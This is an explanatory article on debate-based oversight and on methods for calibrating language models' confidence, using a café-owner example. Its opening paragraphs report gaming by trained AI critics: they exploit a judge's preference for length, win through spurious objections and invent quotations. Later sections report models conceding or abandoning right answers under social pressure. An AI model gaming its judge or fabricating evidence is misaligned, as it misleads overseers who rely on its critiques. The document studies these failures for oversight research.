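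Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words to get these results. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The limit prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers expect a critic to learn to exploit the judge unless something stops it. They note that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) ended with a critic that won through spurious objections.

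The result may also not extend beyond mathematics, which has definite answers that a judge can sometimes work out for itself. Slower learning may account for some of the delay in reward hacking, because debate training used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on the solver.

The experimental results only partly contradict Elasky and colleagues on rebuttals. Letting the solver answer the critic brought no benefit with the normal judge, but it helped when the judge couldn't reason at length. In that setting, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and a reply let the solver expose them.

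### Why the results differ

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something useful that the judge doesn't, and the judge can recognise it when they hear it. This would explain the early successes with hidden passages and the gains among people who knew little about the topics. It also fits the results for the Elasky pairings and for the proprietary models that already knew most of the material about supersonic flight.

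The judge can also be too weak. Gemma lost accuracy although it had more to learn than the stronger models, presumably because it couldn't tell Claude's good arguments from its bad ones. In Kenton's 2024 study, debate could also lower accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. A moderate gap between judge and debaters may be best, but this explanation is tentative because people presumably had the widest gap of all and still benefited.

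The rules also affect whether a debater can honestly say "I have no objection". When experimenters assign a debater to the false side, it argues for that side regardless of what it believes, so the judge never sees that answer. Elasky's critic could say it had no objection. In the training experiment, the prompt offered a free choice, but the reward made one of the options pointless.

### Concessions

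A debater that gives up its own position seems to provide stronger evidence for the opposing claim than one that stays silent. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied pairs of models that had given different answers to expert-level questions, one of them correct. The models tried to identify the point on which they really differed instead of defending fixed positions, and either could adopt the other's answer at each turn. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

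The pairs agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the weaker model almost always accepted the answer they agreed on. The weaker model's answers were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% in ordinary debate, which is about the same as picking one of the two answers at random. But it would have been right 64.6% of the time if it had known which model in each pair was stronger and always trusted that one.

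Jiang and colleagues report how often each model changed its answer from wrong to right, changed it from right to wrong, or kept it. From those figures we can calculate how often a change was a correction.

| Model | Gave up its answer when wrong | Gave up its answer when right | Likelihood ratio that the abandoned answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 1.1 |
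| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% | 1.8 |

GPT-4o's concessions contained no information about who was right. It gave way nearly every time.

Judges can also concede to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time and a judge in the majority 8%. Minority judges who were right gave in somewhat more often than those who were wrong (26% against 18%). In panels of different models, minority judges who were wrong gave in more often than those who were right. The difference between the two kinds of panel could be chance with three judges, but it was clear with seven.

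In Jones and colleagues' study, by contrast, AI advisers were over a hundred times as likely to concede when defending a wrong answer as when defending a right one. They had been told to persuade, and they usually conceded on questions where the right answer was easy to demonstrate. The models in Jiang's experiment faced hard questions and another capable model, and they had been told to work towards agreement. A concession is good evidence when the model had a reason to keep arguing and could have recognised the truth. It may be very weak evidence when the prompt invites agreement, as a friendly conversation with a chatbot does.

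### Critics that object and lose

Losing is also different, because the critic has made an objection and the judge has rejected it. How much this supports the claim depends mainly on the judge. The gpt-oss judge that hallucinated a special rule for 0 would have rejected a sound objection as confidently as a bad one.

Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to label solutions as correct or incorrect and another to convince a fixed judge of the true verdict. The first learned to label accurately, but the second improved only slowly, even though it started from the same model and its rewards depended on the correct answers. So a critic may fail to convince the judge of an error that it could have learned to identify reliably.

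A user therefore has reason to ask for the critic's private verdict. If the café owner finds an objection unconvincing, she can open a new conversation, describe the plan neutrally and ask only whether it will pay for itself within a year. If the answer is still no, she may have rejected the objection because it was badly argued, not because the plan is sound. She can also check part of the objection herself, such as a rent figure or a sales estimate, since the judges who gained most from a critic did some of the checking themselves.

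## Consistency checks and two-sided arguments as measures of confidence

When the café owner asks for a private verdict in a new conversation, she can also ask how confident the model is. If the percentages it gives are too high, researchers have methods for correcting them, several of which use what a rebuttal would contain, such as rival claims, opposing arguments and challenges to the model's answer.

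### Rating the rival claims

A model that assigns 60% confidence to a claim may do so partly because the claim is in its prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin think this suggestibility is strongest when the model has little information about the subject. It can be rational, because someone suggesting a particular birth year is slight evidence for it. But the model might raise its confidence by the same amount for any year the user mentioned.

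Their method, DINCO (short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence), estimates the size of the boost. The model answers a question, produces several rival answers and rates each of them in a separate call. DINCO assumes that suggestibility multiplies every rating in the group by the same number. If exactly one of the claims must be true, the ratings ought to add up to 1, so their actual total is an estimate of that number. The correction is to divide by it:

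**corrected confidence = stated confidence / total stated confidence**

In the Kang Ji-hwan example, the model gave 60% to each of two birth years, 1980 and 1990. The total is 1.2, so confidence in 1980 falls to 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. If a third year also gets 60%, it falls to 0.6 / 1.8, or 33%. If a model instead gives 1980 a rating of 90% and two other years 3% each, the total is 0.96 and the rating stays at 90%. DINCO never raises a rating when the total is below 1, because the list may lack an answer that the model would rate as plausible.

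A high total weakens the evidence from a model's failure to reject a claim. A model that gives three different birth years 60% each, for example, has failed to reject three claims, at least two of which are false. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured these totals for the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, with ten candidate answers for each. Both the mean and the median total were higher on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, although some totals on the wrong ones were close to 0. The opposite would be expected if the model assigned low confidence to every candidate when it lacked the answer. Totals also tended to be higher for wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models, and in biographies.

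The ratings have to come from separate calls, because a model that sees all the rivals together can adjust its percentages to add up to 100, which hides its suggestibility. When Qwen3-8B listed its best guesses with a probability for each in a single reply, its expected calibration error was 0.341, worse than the 0.240 it got when it rated only its own answer.

Rival claims such as "born in 1990" and "born in the year 1990" shouldn't count twice, so DINCO uses a small language model to detect rivals that overlap or don't really conflict, and gives them less weight. Without this step, the error after dividing by the total rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

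Even with weighting, the corrected figure depends on how the alternatives are divided. Suppose a model gives 70% to "the second branch will pay for itself within a year" and 60% to "it won't". The corrected figure is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. If the owner instead splits "it won't" into "in the second year", "later than that" and "never", and a suggestible model gives each of these 60%, the corrected figure is 0.7 / 2.5, or 28%. Most plans and forecasts lack the natural units that birth years have, so neither division is obviously the right one.

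### What the correction achieves

The full version of DINCO averages the corrected rating with *self-consistency*, the share of repeated attempts at the question in which the model gives the same answer. These measures can differ because the answer a model is most likely to write isn't always the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, these answers matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

The table shows the expected calibration error for six models, where lower is better.

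| Model and questions | Model rates its own answer | Self-consistency, 10 samples | Rating divided by the total | Full DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
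| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Dividing by the total reduced the error for every model, though only slightly for Llama. Adding self-consistency helped five of the six models. It worsened the smallest Qwen model's good corrected rating because that model's repeated answers were poorly calibrated.

The correction also distinguishes between claims that received the same raw rating. Qwen3-8B gave so many answers the highest rating that even the strictest cutoff would have accepted 24% of its wrong answers. DINCO assigned different scores to these top-rated answers, and the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.817 to 0.879.

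These results depend on *token probabilities*, the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. In the main version of DINCO, the rating is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct. Chatbot users never see that number, and programmers increasingly can't get it either. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Claude models have never returned token probabilities, that Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and that GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations.

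Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore tested a text-only version, in which the model writes its confidence as a number. With GPT-4.1, its calibration error was 0.161, still far better than 0.547. But the area under the ROC curve was only 0.605, compared with 0.644 for the uncorrected rating and 0.750 for self-consistency. So the text-only version brought the model's average confidence closer to its accuracy but made its confidence no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking each question ten times would have been a better way to decide which claims to doubt.

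### Scores built from arguments

DINCO compares a claim with its rivals without asking the model for reasons. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) at Imperial College London instead score a claim using arguments for and against it. The model writes one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, then rates each between 0 and 1 for how compelling and accurate it is. The claim's starting score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim.

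An existing rule called DF-QuAD combines these numbers. If one side has several arguments, the rule first merges them by multiplying together their distances from 1 and subtracting the result from 1. Two attacks rated 0.5 and 0.6 merge into one of 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.8. It then compares total support *s* with total attack *t* and moves the starting score *b*:

- if the attack is stronger, the score is b − b × (t − s);
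- if the support is stronger, the score is b + (1 − b) × (s − t);
- if they are equal, the score stays at b.

If a claim has a starting score of 0.5, support of 0.6 and an attack of 0.8, the attack exceeds the support by 0.2, and the final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. The system calls a claim true only if its score is above 0.5, so it calls this one false.

The prompt also lets the model write "N/A" if it has no valid and convincing argument. If it writes "N/A" when asked for the attack, and the system counts this as an attack of strength 0, the score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, which changes the verdict from "false" to "true". The rule doesn't account for how likely the model was to find an attack if one existed, so an "N/A" from a model that never finds fault raises the score as much as one from an excellent critic.

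A year later, members of the same group (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) pointed out in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* that the wording of the prompt could cause an "N/A". The prompt told the model to argue only if there was "a non-zero probability that the claim is true", even when the task was to attack the claim. A model certain that a claim was false could follow this instruction by writing "N/A" when it should have had a strong attack, and the failed rebuttal would then be evidence against the claim. They changed "true" to "false" in the prompt for attacks. Models may rarely have made this mistake, since the two that appear in both papers were about as accurate with either prompt.

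### Whether the arguments add anything

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on sets with equal numbers of true and false claims, so guessing would score 50%. The figures below are for one argument on each side.

| Claims | Model | Asked directly | Arguments with a neutral start | Arguments starting from the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 74% | 81% |
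| Multi-step general knowledge | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the starting point is neutral, the arguments alone decide the verdict, and they did worse than a direct question in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and claims. Starting from the model's own confidence removed most of this disadvantage. The models' confidence evidently reflected information about the claims that was missing from their arguments. Adding a second layer, with arguments for and against each argument, didn't reliably help.

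In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 was more accurate when it started from its own confidence, but it was less well calibrated, with a worse Brier score on all three sets of claims. On the general-knowledge claims, the score rose from 0.239 to 0.324, which is worse than answering "50%" every time. GPT-4o mini's Brier scores improved. Llama's own confidence apparently favored the right answer more often than its arguments did, but was too extreme.

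Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the model's ratings of its arguments with more elaborate measures, such as how much the meaning varied when the model wrote the argument ten times. Asking for a rating was the best method, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, in all 36 settings. The models were small, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

The weak point seems to be judging the arguments more than writing them. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* extends the method to claims that may be true, false or uncertain, and lets the model write any number of arguments. On one set of 750 claims, Qwen3-8B was right 63.5% of the time when asked directly. Its accuracy was 55.5% when every argument counted equally, so that only the number on each side mattered, and 58.5% when it rated the arguments itself. A separately trained scorer raised accuracy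 to 67.7% on the same arguments. Training the model to write better arguments had much less effect, giving an accuracy of 59.1%. On a second set, made up of real-world claims, accuracy was about the same with the scorer (46.0%) as when the model was asked directly (45.4%).

Another reason to use such a system is that a person can see where a verdict came from and change it. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly classed a claim as false because of an attack rated 0.9. A user who noticed the faulty reasoning in that attack could lower its rating to 0.5, which would change the verdict to true. The café owner could correct a bad objection this way, but could also dismiss a good one.

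### Arguing both sides in one reply

People have used a simpler version of this exercise for decades. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with firm views on capital punishment to read studies for and against its deterrent effect. People usually find more fault with the study that contradicts their view, and come away more convinced that they were right. Telling them to be as objective as possible didn't prevent this. A strategy psychologists call *consider the opposite* helped, in which they asked themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

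Hsiao tested a similar request on models released between 2024 and 2026. The models judged whether a text was faithful to its source and stated their confidence. In one version of the prompt, they had to write an argument beginning "True because", then one beginning "False because", before deciding. Another version added a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations.

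| Change to the prompt | Effect on calibration error, older models | Effect on calibration error, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Argue both sides | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Warn about overconfidence | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| Both | −4.5 | −3.1 |

The effects are in percentage points, averaged over five older and five newer models. The effects of arguing both sides alone are too small to distinguish from zero, but arguing both sides did lead the models to use more of the confidence scale. With both changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 9.1% to 3.3%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 12.7% to 9.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the older models and rose by 0.7 points for the newer ones.

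Considering the opposite worked with people, but arguing both sides did little for these models. A blunt warning did work with the models, although an appeal for fairness had failed with people. The two experiments measured different things, however, because Lord and colleagues were trying to correct a preference for one side and Hsiao's models had no such preference to correct. Arguing both sides might help more when a user has already told the model which answer she wants. The models were also given the source text, so the results may not carry over to claims that they must judge from memory.

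The warning probably works by lowering the model's confidence in general, which helps only if the model starts out overconfident. It could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

### Holding an answer under challenge

Many users test an answer by replying "Are you sure?" and trust it more if the model doesn't change it. That added trust is justified only if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones.

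Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four models' answers to 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!" Their counts let us calculate the share of right answers that each model lost and the share of wrong answers that it corrected.

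| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 8.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 54.1% | 9.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 6.9% | 14.5% | 71.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 19.2% | 14.2% |

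Saadat and Nemzer don't report how often a model swapped one wrong answer for another, so we can calculate only a minimum for the likelihood ratio of a kept answer. After "Are you sure?", Gemini kept 98.8% of its right answers and at most 77.4% of its wrong ones, so the ratio was at least 1.3. After "You are wrong!", Gemini's ratio was at least 1.4. For Claude and Llama, the minimum after "Are you sure?" was between 1.0 and 1.1. For GPT-5.2 it was only 0.5, so a kept answer could have been evidence for or against being right, depending on how often the model replaced wrong answers with other wrong ones.

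Asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 33.5%. Of the 78 answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, 72 became wrong. A user who trusted the second answer because it seemed more considered would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

The wording of the challenge had a large effect, but its direction differed between models. Claude lost ten times as many right answers after "You are wrong!" as after "Are you sure?", while GPT-5.2 lost fewer than half as many after "You are wrong!" as after "Are you sure?". A user who knows how one model responds to one challenge can't assume much about other models or other wordings.

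Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model for its confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. They added that number to the model's score when its answer was right and subtracted it when the answer was wrong. Gemini had the best average, 69.0, which they read as a sign of good calibration. But Gemini gave 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would also have averaged 69.0 by saying "100" every time. The measure rewards accuracy so heavily that it is a weak test of whether a model's confidence is deserved.

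A model's confidence becomes less trustworthy after an argument. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42, while the error for self-consistency rose less, from 0.20 to 0.28. In 23.7% of the cases where Llama's confidence increased during a conversation, as measured by the probability it gave to its own words, it had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A model that sounds more confident after changing its answer may therefore have been talked into a mistake.

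A small network trained to read Llama's internal state did much better, with errors of 0.05 before the challenge and 0.02 after it. But this requires access to the model's internals and conversations with known answers to train on.

Asking a model to report its confidence during attempts to persuade it can also make it give up right answers sooner, as Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found with six older models in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*. They also trained some of the models to resist persuasion. GPT-4o mini then scored 98.6% for robustness, where 100% would mean that it never gave up a right answer. The score doesn't count wrong answers. If training made the model equally likely to keep those, we couldn't use its persistence to judge whether an answer was right.

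### Why some answers are easier to dislodge

Two answers that a model rates equally highly may not be equally secure. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. DINCO checks for this kind of competing claim.

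They define a belief's stability by taking the other statements the model doesn't reject and asking whether the belief stays above a threshold when the model assumes each one. Stability is the share of statements for which it does, so a belief that survives 88 out of 100 has a stability of 0.88. To estimate this, they train a classifier on the model's internal activity while it reads sentences of the form "Given x, P". They then match beliefs that a model holds equally strongly but that differ in stability, and challenge each one three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, support for the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The effects were mostly small, and the estimate was clearly above zero in only 11 of the 36.

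Stability may therefore help predict which answers a model will abandon, but it doesn't measure truth. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that no counterevidence changed would be highly stable.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Self-consistency relies on the idea that separate attempts should agree if a model can work out the right answer, and scatter if it is guessing. The question also needn't contain the claim, which avoids one source of suggestibility. Instead of asking whether the second branch will pay for itself within a year, the owner can start ten new conversations, ask in each how long it will take, and count how many answers are under a year.

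Drawing more samples soon stops helping. Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples to 100 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and saw almost no improvement in calibration. Extra samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces an answer, but the model may produce a false answer nearly every time.

*Cross-examination* tests an answer for contradictions with other things the model says. The examiner, a person or another model, asks questions whose answers the claim depends on. Suppose the model agrees that the second branch will earn back its cost of £60,000 within a year. In separate conversations, the owner asks how many customers a café on that street would get (150 a day), what they would spend (£5 each), how much of that would be profit (10%) and how many days a year it would open (300). Those answers imply a profit of £22,500 a year. At least one of the model's answers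 must be wrong, and she now has particular figures to check. She uses separate conversations because a model that can see its earlier answer may choose figures to fit it.

The consistency check that takes the least effort is to ask the model about both the claim and its negation. The model gave a 70% chance that the second branch would pay for itself and a 60% chance that it wouldn't. These add up to 30 points too many, but the check doesn't show which rating to lower. Dividing each rating by the total assumes that both are too high by the same factor, which may not be true if one of the two prompts reveals what the user hopes.

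All these checks can catch a model that is guessing, but they miss a model that has learned something false. Suppose every text the model was trained on describes a busy bus route past the new site, but the council cancelled the route last month. If asked ten times, the model answers each time that buses stop outside. It gives 95% to "the site is on a bus route" and 4% to the negation. Because the total is below 1, DINCO leaves the rating at 95%. The model's answers about passenger numbers and stops are consistent because they come from the same outdated sources. It would probably also say yes if the owner asked whether it was sure, since all those sources support the claim.

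Wang and Stengel-Eskin reasoned that if wrong answers came from misconceptions, totals would be about the same on right and wrong answers. They found higher totals on wrong answers, which suggests that many of the errors in their tests were guesses, which DINCO can correct. The balance could be different for other subjects. If 60% of a model's errors on some subject were consistent misconceptions, passing a consistency check could never have a likelihood ratio above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, however thorough the check.

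A second model may share the first one's misconceptions. Dies and colleagues compared the stability of beliefs shared by pairs of models, after adjusting for how strongly each model held them. In 99% of pairs, the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or unusually fragile in both models. The correlations were modest, with medians from 0.23 to 0.31 depending on the subject, and some of the overlap may come from the statements themselves or from how the researchers measured stability.

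### Calibration and cost

Some methods need only one reply, but the best calibrated ones need ten or more. The table lists the number of model calls per claim or question. Calibration figures from different experiments aren't directly comparable because the models and questions differed.

| Method | Model calls | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Rating an answer directly | 1 | Error of 0.19 to 0.55 in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests |
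| Arguing both sides in one reply | 1, but longer | No clear gain in Hsiao's tests without the warning |
| "Are you sure?" | 1 more after the answer | Gives no percentage, and its value depends on the model and the wording |
| Arguments scored with DF-QuAD, one on each side | 5 | Brier score of 0.14 to 0.33 in Zhou and colleagues' tests |
| Self-consistency | 10 | Error of 0.07 to 0.30 in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests |
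| Full DINCO | 5 repeated answers and 5 rivals, each with a rating | Error of 0.04 to 0.18 in the same tests |

DINCO used 32% more computing than ten rounds of self-consistency, because the model has to rate each rival as well as write it. Writing and rating the rivals in one step reduced the extra computing to about 10%. Self-consistency with 100 samples used 7.6 times as much computing as DINCO and was still less well calibrated.

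The number of model calls needed for argument scores grows quickly. One argument on each side takes two calls to write, two to rate and one for the model's confidence in the claim. Adding an argument for and against each of those two arguments raises the total from 5 calls to 13. Asking the model directly was usually at least as accurate, so the extra calls are mainly useful for producing reasons that a person can inspect.

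The overconfidence warning is only one sentence long and reduced the error by three to five points in Hsiao's tests. For someone with only a chat window, it gives the most benefit for the effort of these methods. However, the experiments only used questions whose answers were already known, while the café owner is asking about the future.
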